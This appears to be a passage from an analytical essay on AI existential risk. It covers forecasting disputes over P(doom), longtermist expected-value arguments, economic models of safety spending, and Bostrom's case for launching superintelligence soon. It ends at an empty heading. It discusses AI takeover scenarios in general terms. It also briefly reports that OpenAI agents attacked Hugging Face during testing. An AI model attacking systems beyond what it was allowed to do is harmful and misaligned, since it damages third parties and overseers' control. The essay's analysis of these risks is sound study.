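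The other reason is that a maths benchmark measures how fast AI is improving, and the dispute is only partly about speed. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Their median probability of AI-caused extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%. So even a superforecaster who admitted badly underestimating AI progress could still give a probability only a third as high as the AI experts' figure. The remaining disagreement is about what AGI would do once it existed, which no benchmark has tested. The next batch of questions, due in 2030, will have the same weakness. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, while domain experts gave 9%.

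Surviving until 2100 would tell us little about which estimate was better. If you gave equal weight to a forecaster who put the risk of extinction by then at 3% and one who put it at 0.38%, humanity's survival would lower your confidence in the more worried forecaster only from 50% to 49.3%. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, but nobody would be alive to use it.

### Who answers, and how the question is worded

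Selection affects the small surveys most. People who think AI is harmless rarely end up leading AI safety organisations, so a median of 25% among those who do is unsurprising. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee at a public event on AI risk at Harvard chose the 40–60% range. The question was adapted from one that AI researchers had answered with 5%.

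The tournament had a milder version of the problem. In a discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader noted that, according to the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about existential risk is common among effective altruists. Half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, said he had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with.

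The survey of AI researchers withstands criticism better. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that almost everyone who started the survey finished it. Stronger evidence against bias is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. However, this means that some of the support for the 5% figure comes from people who had barely considered the question.

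People who have thought more about the risk tend to give somewhat higher figures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) likewise links experts' disagreement to their familiarity with the main ideas in AI safety. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

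Wording can distort answers even in a well-run survey. The researchers' median estimate was 5% that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment, but 10% that it would do so because humans lost control of it. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is only one way the first could happen. Different people answered the two questions, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers and not in any individual's. Adding a 100-year limit to the broader question left the median at 5%. Many respondents may have used 5% to mean "unlikely but worth worrying about".

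The most extreme wording effect came from members of the public. When the tournament's organisers asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they first gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. The format and the examples changed together, so it is unclear which mattered. Specialists with settled views are probably harder to sway, but nobody has shown how much harder. Grace doubts that her respondents answered 5% when they had a minuscule number in mind, because 0% or 1% would have been a more natural answer. That seems right, though it gives no reason to think 5% is accurate.

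### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

A forecaster can estimate a probability from similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. But the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution tell us very little about whether people could control a superintelligence. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because physicists know how the frequency of impacts falls as their size increases, and can work out how large an impact would ruin world agriculture. There is no such theory for technology and politics.

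That leaves personal judgement, which we might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. The second would rate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times too likely, but such events are rare and the penalty for each is tiny. With the logarithmic score, the perfect forecaster's average advantage is roughly 1 in 10,000. The number of forecasts needed to detect an advantage is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart. With the Brier score, another standard measure, it would take about a trillion.

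Some people expect these estimates to be exaggerated, for several reasons. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high P(doom) can signal membership in the AI safety community. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is unlimited, so a forecaster who is unsure between several small probabilities does better to choose a larger one.

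Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They object to governments using these probabilities to justify costly restrictions, such as limits on openly released models, because a government owes the people it restricts an explanation they can assess. They do not object to researchers making such forecasts, and they accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find them helpful. They also favour forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters have shown skill.

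Later evidence has weakened one of their supporting claims. They wrote that anyone who insisted on using the tournament's figures should prefer the superforecasters', because domain experts generally forecast worse. The 2025 check found the two groups about equally accurate overall, with the domain experts ahead on AI. The central argument still holds, because success at forecasting benchmark results doesn't show that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction.

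### Deciding without a reliable number

The objection that nobody can justify an estimate of 5% applies equally to an estimate of 0.01%. In a comment on the AI Snake Oil essay, Aryeh Englander pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is itself a confident judgement about the risk. They recommend policies that would do good even if the danger were negligible, and Englander asked whether policies shouldn't also do good if the danger is high.

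Grace adds that every policy on AI already relies on a guess about the future, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. On expected cost alone, the rule is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule because the probability is unknowable acts as it would if it were sure the probability was below 0.1%. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also defends using probabilities for unique events in policy, and discloses that she works for Metaculus.

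Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that expected loss isn't the only test, because people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a serious argument against coercive laws, but a much weaker one against grants or career choices, which don't restrict anyone's freedom.

It can help to ask directly about the decision, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* does in a 2026 survey of 111 national security professionals. Of the respondents, 61% thought the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Respondents could give that answer with very different probabilities in mind.

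Ines's threshold for leaving AI safety is 0.5%, which lies between the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Which group she believes therefore matters a great deal, even though both estimates cover only extinction. Tomas's threshold is 50%, twice the median estimate among AI safety leaders, so a better forecast is unlikely to change his plans.

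## The argument from future generations

Someone choosing between AI safety and malaria nets has to decide how bad an existential catastrophe would be, which Ines and Tomas didn't have to do because they were comparing two existential risks. The most ambitious answer comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A catastrophe would harm people alive now and also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after them. There could be so many of these people that even a tiny cut in the risk would do more good than almost anything else.

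### From galaxies to malaria nets

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considered how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy and has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. Even so, Bostrom concluded that developing technology safely matters far more than developing it quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can change the start date only by years or decades, so whether humanity ever settles them matters much more than when. He estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Bostrom's title referred to the loss from delay, but according to a reference entry called *Astronomical waste*, writers who cite it in support of longtermism typically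 mean the loss from never expanding at all.

Ord's *The Precipice* added that the danger is unusually high now. He estimated the risk over the next century at one in six, compared with about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes such as asteroids.

The most careful version comes from the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The future could contain vastly more people than the present.
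2. A life matters equally whenever somebody lives it.
3. It is better for future people to exist and live good lives than for nobody to exist in their place.
4. People today can make an existential catastrophe at least slightly less likely.
5. We should judge options by their expected value, even when the probabilities are small.
6. So even a small cut in existential risk can outweigh the best work that helps only the present.

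Greaves and MacAskill use malaria nets as their benchmark for helping people now. Nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and they guess that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The billion would then lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. What that is worth depends on how many people the future holds:

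| Expected number of future people | Value of $100 spent on AI safety, in lives saved |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 |

The restricted estimate leaves out space settlement and conscious machines, and assumes 10 billion people a century for a million years. Even on this estimate, AI safety is 4,000 times as cost-effective as bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the figures on AI.

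The argument also fails if later lives count for less simply because they come later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Nearly all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, but economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey in which 38% of economists who specialise in discounting favoured a rate of zero.

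### Why a high risk can weaken the argument

It seems obvious that the more dangerous this century is, the more important it is to make it safer. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that this is often wrong. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life, and let *r* be the risk of extinction in every century, including this one. If humanity survives this century, it gets the value of this century, probably the next one too, and so on:

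value of surviving this century = *v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v* ÷ *r*

At 20% risk per century, surviving this one is worth only five centuries of human life, because extinction will probably come soon anyway. Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so:

gain = (*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

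Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. This is because a higher risk means there is more to prevent but also a shorter expected future to save.

Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one raises the value of reducing risk only modestly. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut at 20% risk is worth 4.5*v*. If every century had equal value, a project that somehow cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth about 0.56*v*.

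The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is *r* this century and then falls for good to a much lower level, *s*. Surviving this century is now worth *v* ÷ *s*, so:

gain = *f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *s*

With *r* at 20%, *f* at 10% and *s* at 0.1%, the gain is 20*v*, two hundred times as much as before. Thorstad calls the assumption behind this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. The dangerous period has to be short and the safety afterwards has to be very great, as his formula shows for the same 10% cut:

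| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 27*v* | 0.1*v* |

*High risk, low reward* compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. They should do everything they can to survive if the danger lasts a weekend. But if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which people behave in a similar way. Acknowledging the risk of extinction makes them more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it.

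If the danger lasts only a century, the gain is proportional to *r* again, and the common-sense view is right. This fits Thorstad's 2026 point that doubts about AI takeover may also weaken the case for longtermism, because many longtermists call AI this century's leading existential risk.

Thorstad's reply is a strong argument against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but a weaker one against the claim that it is worth doing. If Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what $1 billion achieves is right, and each century contains 10 billion lives, then with a constant 20% risk per century, AI safety would save the equivalent of one life for every $2,000. That is about twice as good as bed nets, so nets would come out ahead if the guess were too high by more than about a factor of two. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, the cost would be $10 per life.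 Thorstad accepts that work on existential risk could still be quite valuable.

Very fast expansion would also avoid his result, even without lasting safety. In one of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios, people settle the solar system, and about a billion times 10 billion of them live there each century. If that began two thousand years from now, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth over a million centuries like ours, even with a 20% risk in every century. If it began ten thousand years from now, it would add almost nothing, because humanity would almost certainly be gone by then. Thorstad doubts that people would expand so aggressively, and points out that demographers expect the population to shrink.

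### Whether AI would bring lasting safety

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the danger to pass, and finds none sufficient. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained how wisdom would make the risk hundreds of times smaller. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in an economic model. But that model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the risks that worry people most come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence, which could follow them to Mars.

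He leaves out a fourth reason, the most important one here, which is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period. A well-aligned superintelligence might detect engineered viruses early, continuously enforce arms treaties, and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. The risk of AI takeover might also be largely a one-time event. Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist, but with AI the most dangerous step may be over once people have handed important decisions to systems that actually share their aims. Someone who expects this to happen within decades has a reason to think the time of perils will be short.

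However, solving alignment would not be enough. About ten percentage points of Ord's one-in-six risk come from AI. If that part disappeared after this century but the other 7% or so remained, the gain in Thorstad's example would be about 0.3*v* instead of 20*v*. AI would have to suppress nearly all the other dangers, including the ones it helps to create. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a scenario in which the yearly risk of extinction instead rises with output as AI makes the world steadily richer.

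The safety would also have to last for thousands of years. Greaves and MacAskill give a reason to think it could in their account of how a dictatorship might become permanent: an AI ruler could copy itself, never age, and watch for any sign of rebellion. The institutions that could keep a good future safe for a million years look uncomfortably like the ones that could trap people in a terrible one. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but he lists as a weak point in his own case the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

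An advocate doesn't need to be confident that the risk will fall, though. Even a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this century would make the 10% cut worth about 2*v*, twenty times the result with constant risk. This is a good reply to anyone who objects only that the time of perils is unproven. But most of the expected value then comes from a possibility the advocate thinks is very unlikely, and the advocate still has to justify the 1%.

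### Whether future people count, and whether their lives would be good

Many people think there is nothing wrong with deciding not to have a child, even if the child would have been happy. Person-affecting views apply the same reasoning to human extinction. On these views, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the trillions of future lives it prevents don't add to the harm, because people who never exist aren't worse off.

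In 2003, Bostrom considered how bad extinction would be for people already alive. If none of them could live to benefit from settling the stars, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought that loss was in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. If living people had even a 1% chance of enormously long lives through new technology, survival would matter far more to them, but so would getting the technology quickly. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper.

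Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI takeover may differ from extinction. A superintelligence might fill the galaxy with conscious AI systems, or a dictator might use AI to rule a huge population forever. Vast numbers of beings would then exist whether or not the takeover was prevented, and work done today would affect how well they lived. This matters on most views about population. The reply fails if the AI systems that replace us feel nothing, because the outcome would then be much like extinction. It also fails on the strictest person-affecting views, which hold that two futures containing different individuals can't be compared. But those views make it hard to justify acting on climate change, since most of its victims are not yet born and any serious climate policy will change who is born.

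Another worry is that the future may be bad. The argument assumes that future lives will be worth living on average, but a civilisation that farmed animals on other planets, or created digital minds that suffered, might contain more misery than happiness. Preventing extinction would then make things worse. Uncertainty about whether the future will be good isn't enough to defeat the argument. Someone who gives a 60% chance to a good future and 40% to an equally bad one should value survival a fifth as much as someone certain of a good future, and a fifth of an astronomical number is still astronomical. If the chance of a good future is below 50%, survival has negative expected value. Greaves and MacAskill answer that making AI safer would still help, because it would improve a civilisation that was going to exist anyway. That is a good reason to work on how the future goes, which MacAskill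 later came to emphasise over survival, but it doesn't justify working on risks that would kill everyone.

### Whether anyone can foresee the effects

Almost everything people do changes the distant future. Driving to the shops delays other drivers, which changes when some of them conceive children, and after a few centuries the world contains different people. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people can ignore such effects when deciding whether to go shopping, because the effects are as likely to be good as bad. They think AI safety work is different because it has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to say the work is no more likely to succeed than to do harm.

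Greaves and MacAskill also discuss the harder case of a medieval longtermist, who would probably have known nothing of the value of science and might have tried to help future generations by spreading Christianity by force. They reply that people can only act on what they have reason to believe at the time. That defends the medieval longtermist from being called irrational, but it doesn't make spreading Christianity by force a good idea. The example should also lower anyone's confidence that their own plans will help.

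Work meant to reduce extinction risk can end up increasing it. Greaves and MacAskill use asteroid detection as one of their best-quantified examples of reducing that risk. But if people also learned to deflect asteroids, they could direct them at the Earth, and Thorstad notes that Ord and others consider this a bigger danger than the asteroids themselves. AI safety research could also backfire, for example by making models reliable enough to sell sooner. Doing more research before acting is a sensible response, and Greaves and MacAskill recommend funding it. They name cluelessness as one of the three weakest points in their case, along with the cost-effectiveness figures and the treatment of tiny probabilities.

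### Pascal's mugging

In a story Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal is almost certain the man is lying. But the mugger can keep raising the reward until, on expected value, Pascal ought to hand over the wallet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning.

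Critics object to how longtermists calculate the value of reducing existential risk. An essay from global dis:connect, a research centre, cites Bostrom's claim that lowering this risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would do a hundred billion times as much good as saving a billion people. The essay argues that such arithmetic makes every near-term cause look insignificant. According to a summary of a later paper, Thorstad thinks leading models overstate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude, even if we accept that decisions should follow expected value.

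Refusing to follow it also has a drawback, however. Suppose a long series of gambles starts with saving a thousand lives for certain. Each gamble is very slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but would save far more people. Taking the next gamble seems reasonable every time, yet the series ends with a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives. Anyone who prefers saving the thousand for certain to taking the final gamble must refuse some step along the way, and accept that at that step no increase in the number of lives saved, however large, could make up for a minute drop in the probability of saving them. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively find that harder to accept than the final gamble, but they call the objection one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

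### A 10% risk and a one-in-ten-billion difference

Many people worried about AI reject the comparison with the mugger because they put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 10%, which is far from tiny. People also take precautions against much smaller risks. Greaves and MacAskill note that people wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. They guess that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which is ten times that risk. A government that spent the money would therefore not be acting on a far-fetched chance.

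This answers the objection for societies, but less well for individuals. For someone choosing what to do, the relevant probability is that their choice makes the difference, which can be tiny even when the danger is large. On the same figures, a $10,000 donation would lower the risk by about one in ten billion. Ines's career would lower it by one in a million, by her invented estimates.

A common reply is that the donor is like a voter. A single vote almost never decides an election, but many people think they should vote when much depends on the result, and few would call them fanatical. The comparison is fair if the donor belongs to a large effort with a realistic chance of success, but much weaker if the whole effort is unlikely to work, as Tomas believes.

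A high P(doom) also doesn't make the number of future lives at stake any more certain. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01% chance of people filling the Milky Way contributes at least 10³² expected lives, far more than any more modest scenario. Someone could be right about a 10% risk and still be relying on a tiny probability for nearly all the value at stake. This is why the restricted estimate matters so much. It assumes only that humanity lasts a million years on Earth, though even that requires the danger to pass. And a donor who refuses to act on one-in-ten-billion chances could, without contradiction, vote for a government that promised to spend the billion.

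## The argument from people alive today

Even a government that gives no weight to future generations can have a reason to spend heavily on preventing an AI catastrophe, because a catastrophe could kill its living citizens. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much, using the response to COVID-19 as a starting point. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that high. But concern for people alive today can also be a reason to develop advanced AI sooner, if it would cure the diseases that will otherwise kill them.

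### What avoiding a 1% risk is worth

Jones's calculation uses the value of a statistical life, which is the total a large group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. Economists estimate it from surveys, the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, and spending on safety products such as smoke alarms. American agencies use figures of around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

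At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, which is about $85,000. If the danger comes at some point in the next 20 years, spreading the $100,000 over that period gives $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person.

This would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk. Jones therefore built a model in which a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. After about ten years, humanity either dies out or survives, and the survivors live out the rest of their lives. The person chooses the level of spending that maximises:

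satisfaction from consumption now + (1 − remaining risk) × discounted value of later life

Spending has diminishing returns, and some of the risk may be impossible to remove at any price.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
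| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Discount rate | About 1% a year | Fixed |
| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

When spending is small, the best share of GDP to spend each year is roughly:

value of the lives that spending could save − 1 ÷ (effectiveness × years)

In ten years, a 40-year-old will have about 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 times what a person consumes in a year. Avoiding a 1% risk would therefore be worth 1.2 years of income, or 0.6 if money can remove only half of the risk. Subtracting the second term, 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.2, leaves 0.4, or 40% of GDP. This is far too large for the approximation to be accurate, because giving up 40% of your income hurts more than twice as much as giving up 20%.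 The exact answer is 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Spending at least 1% of GDP was worthwhile in 65% of them, and the average worthwhile amount was 8.1% of GDP. When he allowed for risks of up to 10%, the share rose from 65% to 86.5%. Both shares depend on ranges Jones chose, and nobody has measured how effective the spending would be, so neither is the probability that such spending is wise.

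### When the answer is zero

In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was nothing. These were mostly cases where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, making the spending five times less effective reduces the best amount to zero, as does lowering the risk to 0.1%.

How much to spend therefore depends heavily on whose estimate of the risk is right. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction, or about 0.4% a decade if the risk is spread evenly over the rest of the century. With Jones's other baseline inputs, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.05% a decade, which would justify no spending.

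But a result of zero in this model is a poor reason to refuse the first billion dollars. Jones sets the effectiveness of spending by asking what an entire year's GDP would achieve, and spending in a small, neglected field might achieve far more per dollar. His model is more useful for showing that ordinary concern for the living could justify a very large budget than for deciding how large it should be.

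### What governments pay to stop asteroids

Governments may not value protection from extinction as highly as Jones's figures imply. In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of his paper, Chevalier (2025) compares AI with asteroids, which could also destroy a city or end civilisation. By her generous estimate, the US has spent $3 billion on asteroid defence. She guesses that this lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million, which would save about 4,000 lives in expectation. That is roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation.

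Chevalier's estimate of how much the government values a life assumes that more money would have bought more safety at the same price. She accepts that this may be wrong, in which case a low cost per life could just mean that the programme was a bargain. Still, she thinks spending is probably low by the usual standards, even though the public likes asteroid defence. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't do it.

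One explanation is that people find very small probabilities hard to judge. Another is free-riding. Someone who stays at home during a pandemic mainly protects themselves, but a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, so other countries can leave it to pay. Chevalier expects this to be worse for AI. If the United States slowed its AI development, countries keener on the economic benefits might take more risks. Her comparison is better evidence of what governments will pay than of what they should, and she still agrees with Jones that society should be investing significantly.

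### Why governments might ignore the longtermist argument

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments should base their policy on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the longtermist argument demands too much. If losing future generations would be overwhelmingly bad morally, almost any sacrifice today would be worth a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government that believed this might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would soon lose most citizens' support.

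Their own calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together:

1. Ord's estimates imply a 17% chance over the next century of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or about 1.85% per decade.
2. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
3. A package of measures costing less than $400 billion would lower the risk of catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save over 180,000 American lives in expectation.
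4. At $7 million per life, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would be worth its cost for their sake alone.

The third step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining many worlds that fit our evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The claim is modest, but it is only a judgement. They also treat Ord's 10% risk from AI as if every such catastrophe would kill billions, although his figure includes futures in which people survive but no longer hold power.

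AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, so most of the calculation concerns other spending. On the same assumptions, though, the AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

Shulman and Thornley think this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because the best measures pass the cost-benefit test anyway and each further measure reduces the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Whichever measure came first would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but the second would reduce it by only a further quarter of a point.

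The main exception is measures such as refuges, which would save few living people but might let survivors rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens were willing to pay. Even $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

But a problem can pass a cost-benefit test without being a top priority. In the earlier example, Tomas thought that 1,000 more people working on AI would lower existential risk by only 1 in 5,000. If the catastrophe were extinction, that reduction would still save 68,000 American lives in expectation, worth $680 billion at $10 million per life. Employing those people for ten years at $500,000 a year each would cost $5 billion. Tomas should therefore want the government to hire them, even though he would do more good by working on pandemics.

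### Why living people might want AI sooner

Shulman and Thornley note that very cautious regulation could deprive living people of technologies that would improve and extend their lives. Jones examined this trade-off in a 2024 paper, asking what risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people who already have plenty. But he found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered death rates, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. His 2025 paper is about how much to spend on safety if AI development goes ahead anyway, so the two results are compatible.

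Bostrom (2026) takes the argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. It has three inputs:

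- Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. This is global life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age of a little over 30, rounded to a convenient figure.
- With a successful launch, everybody would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever. At about 0.07% a year, they would live for another 1,400 years on average.
- There is a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone immediately.

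Launching increases life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. At 97%, people have a 3% chance of 1,400 years, which averages 42 years instead of 40.

The threshold depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%. The model also leaves out safety research done during a delay, other ways of extending life, and most people's reluctance to bet the years they have on a small chance of many more. Above all, it leaves out future generations. If someone valued humanity's survival as much as another 1,400 years of their own life, and expected humanity to survive without superintelligence, their threshold would be 49%, or 9% if they valued humanity's survival ten times as much.

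That is a striking change of emphasis for Bostrom, whose 2003 paper put safety far ahead of speed, though he has not said he was wrong. The earlier calculation counted everyone who might ever live, while the new one counts only people alive now. He left an updated analysis of the wider question for future work.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. With the inputs above, his formula gives these delays:

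| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

These yearly falls in risk are proportional, so a 20% risk that falls by 10% becomes 18%. Long delays make sense mainly when the risk is high and progress is slow but useful. If progress is very slow, waiting is often pointless, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

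If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%. Waiting another year would lower it by just under two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die in the meantime and miss an 81% chance of a very long life.

Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate is too high. He gets it by assuming a constant rate that gives people 40 more years on average, but real deaths are concentrated in old age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With that rate, the same formula gives a best delay of about 11 years instead of 8 months for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but Bostrom's simple timing model still exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

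Other refinements lengthen or shorten the best delay. With the same 20% risk and Bostrom's original death rate, discounting future years at 3% lengthens it from 8 months to 2.6 years, because distant centuries of life become less valuable. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people also care less about each additional year the more years they already have, the best delay is about a year.

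One of Bostrom's models separates the time before anyone can build AGI from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He assumes that safety research is fairly slow before AGI exists, because nobody can study the real system. Once it exists, he assumes that progress is very fast for weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year, because researchers can test the system and use it to help with their work. Progress then slows because the easiest problems have been solved. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Another model adds safety tests, whose results determine the length of the pause.

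The case for a late pause is persuasive if Bostrom is right about the burst of safety progress, but he assumes this burst without estimating it from evidence. He also assumes that nothing catastrophic happens before people launch the system. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and a much more capable system might cause a catastrophe at that stage.

Bostrom warns that attempts to pause could backfire by moving AI development into military or secret programmes, or by turning a short moratorium into a permanent ban. He thinks a pause by the leading company is relatively attractive, because it ends automatically when competitors catch up. But he notes that the top companies are only months apart, which leaves little time for the pause that often comes out best in his own model.

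People can conclude that some risk is worth taking without holding a person-affecting view. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of deploying AGI against the other existential risks humanity faces while waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. People who mainly valued their own survival would accept more risk, so better safety techniques might lead them to deploy AGI sooner and wouldn't always reduce existential risk.

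### Whether the patient has agreed to surgery

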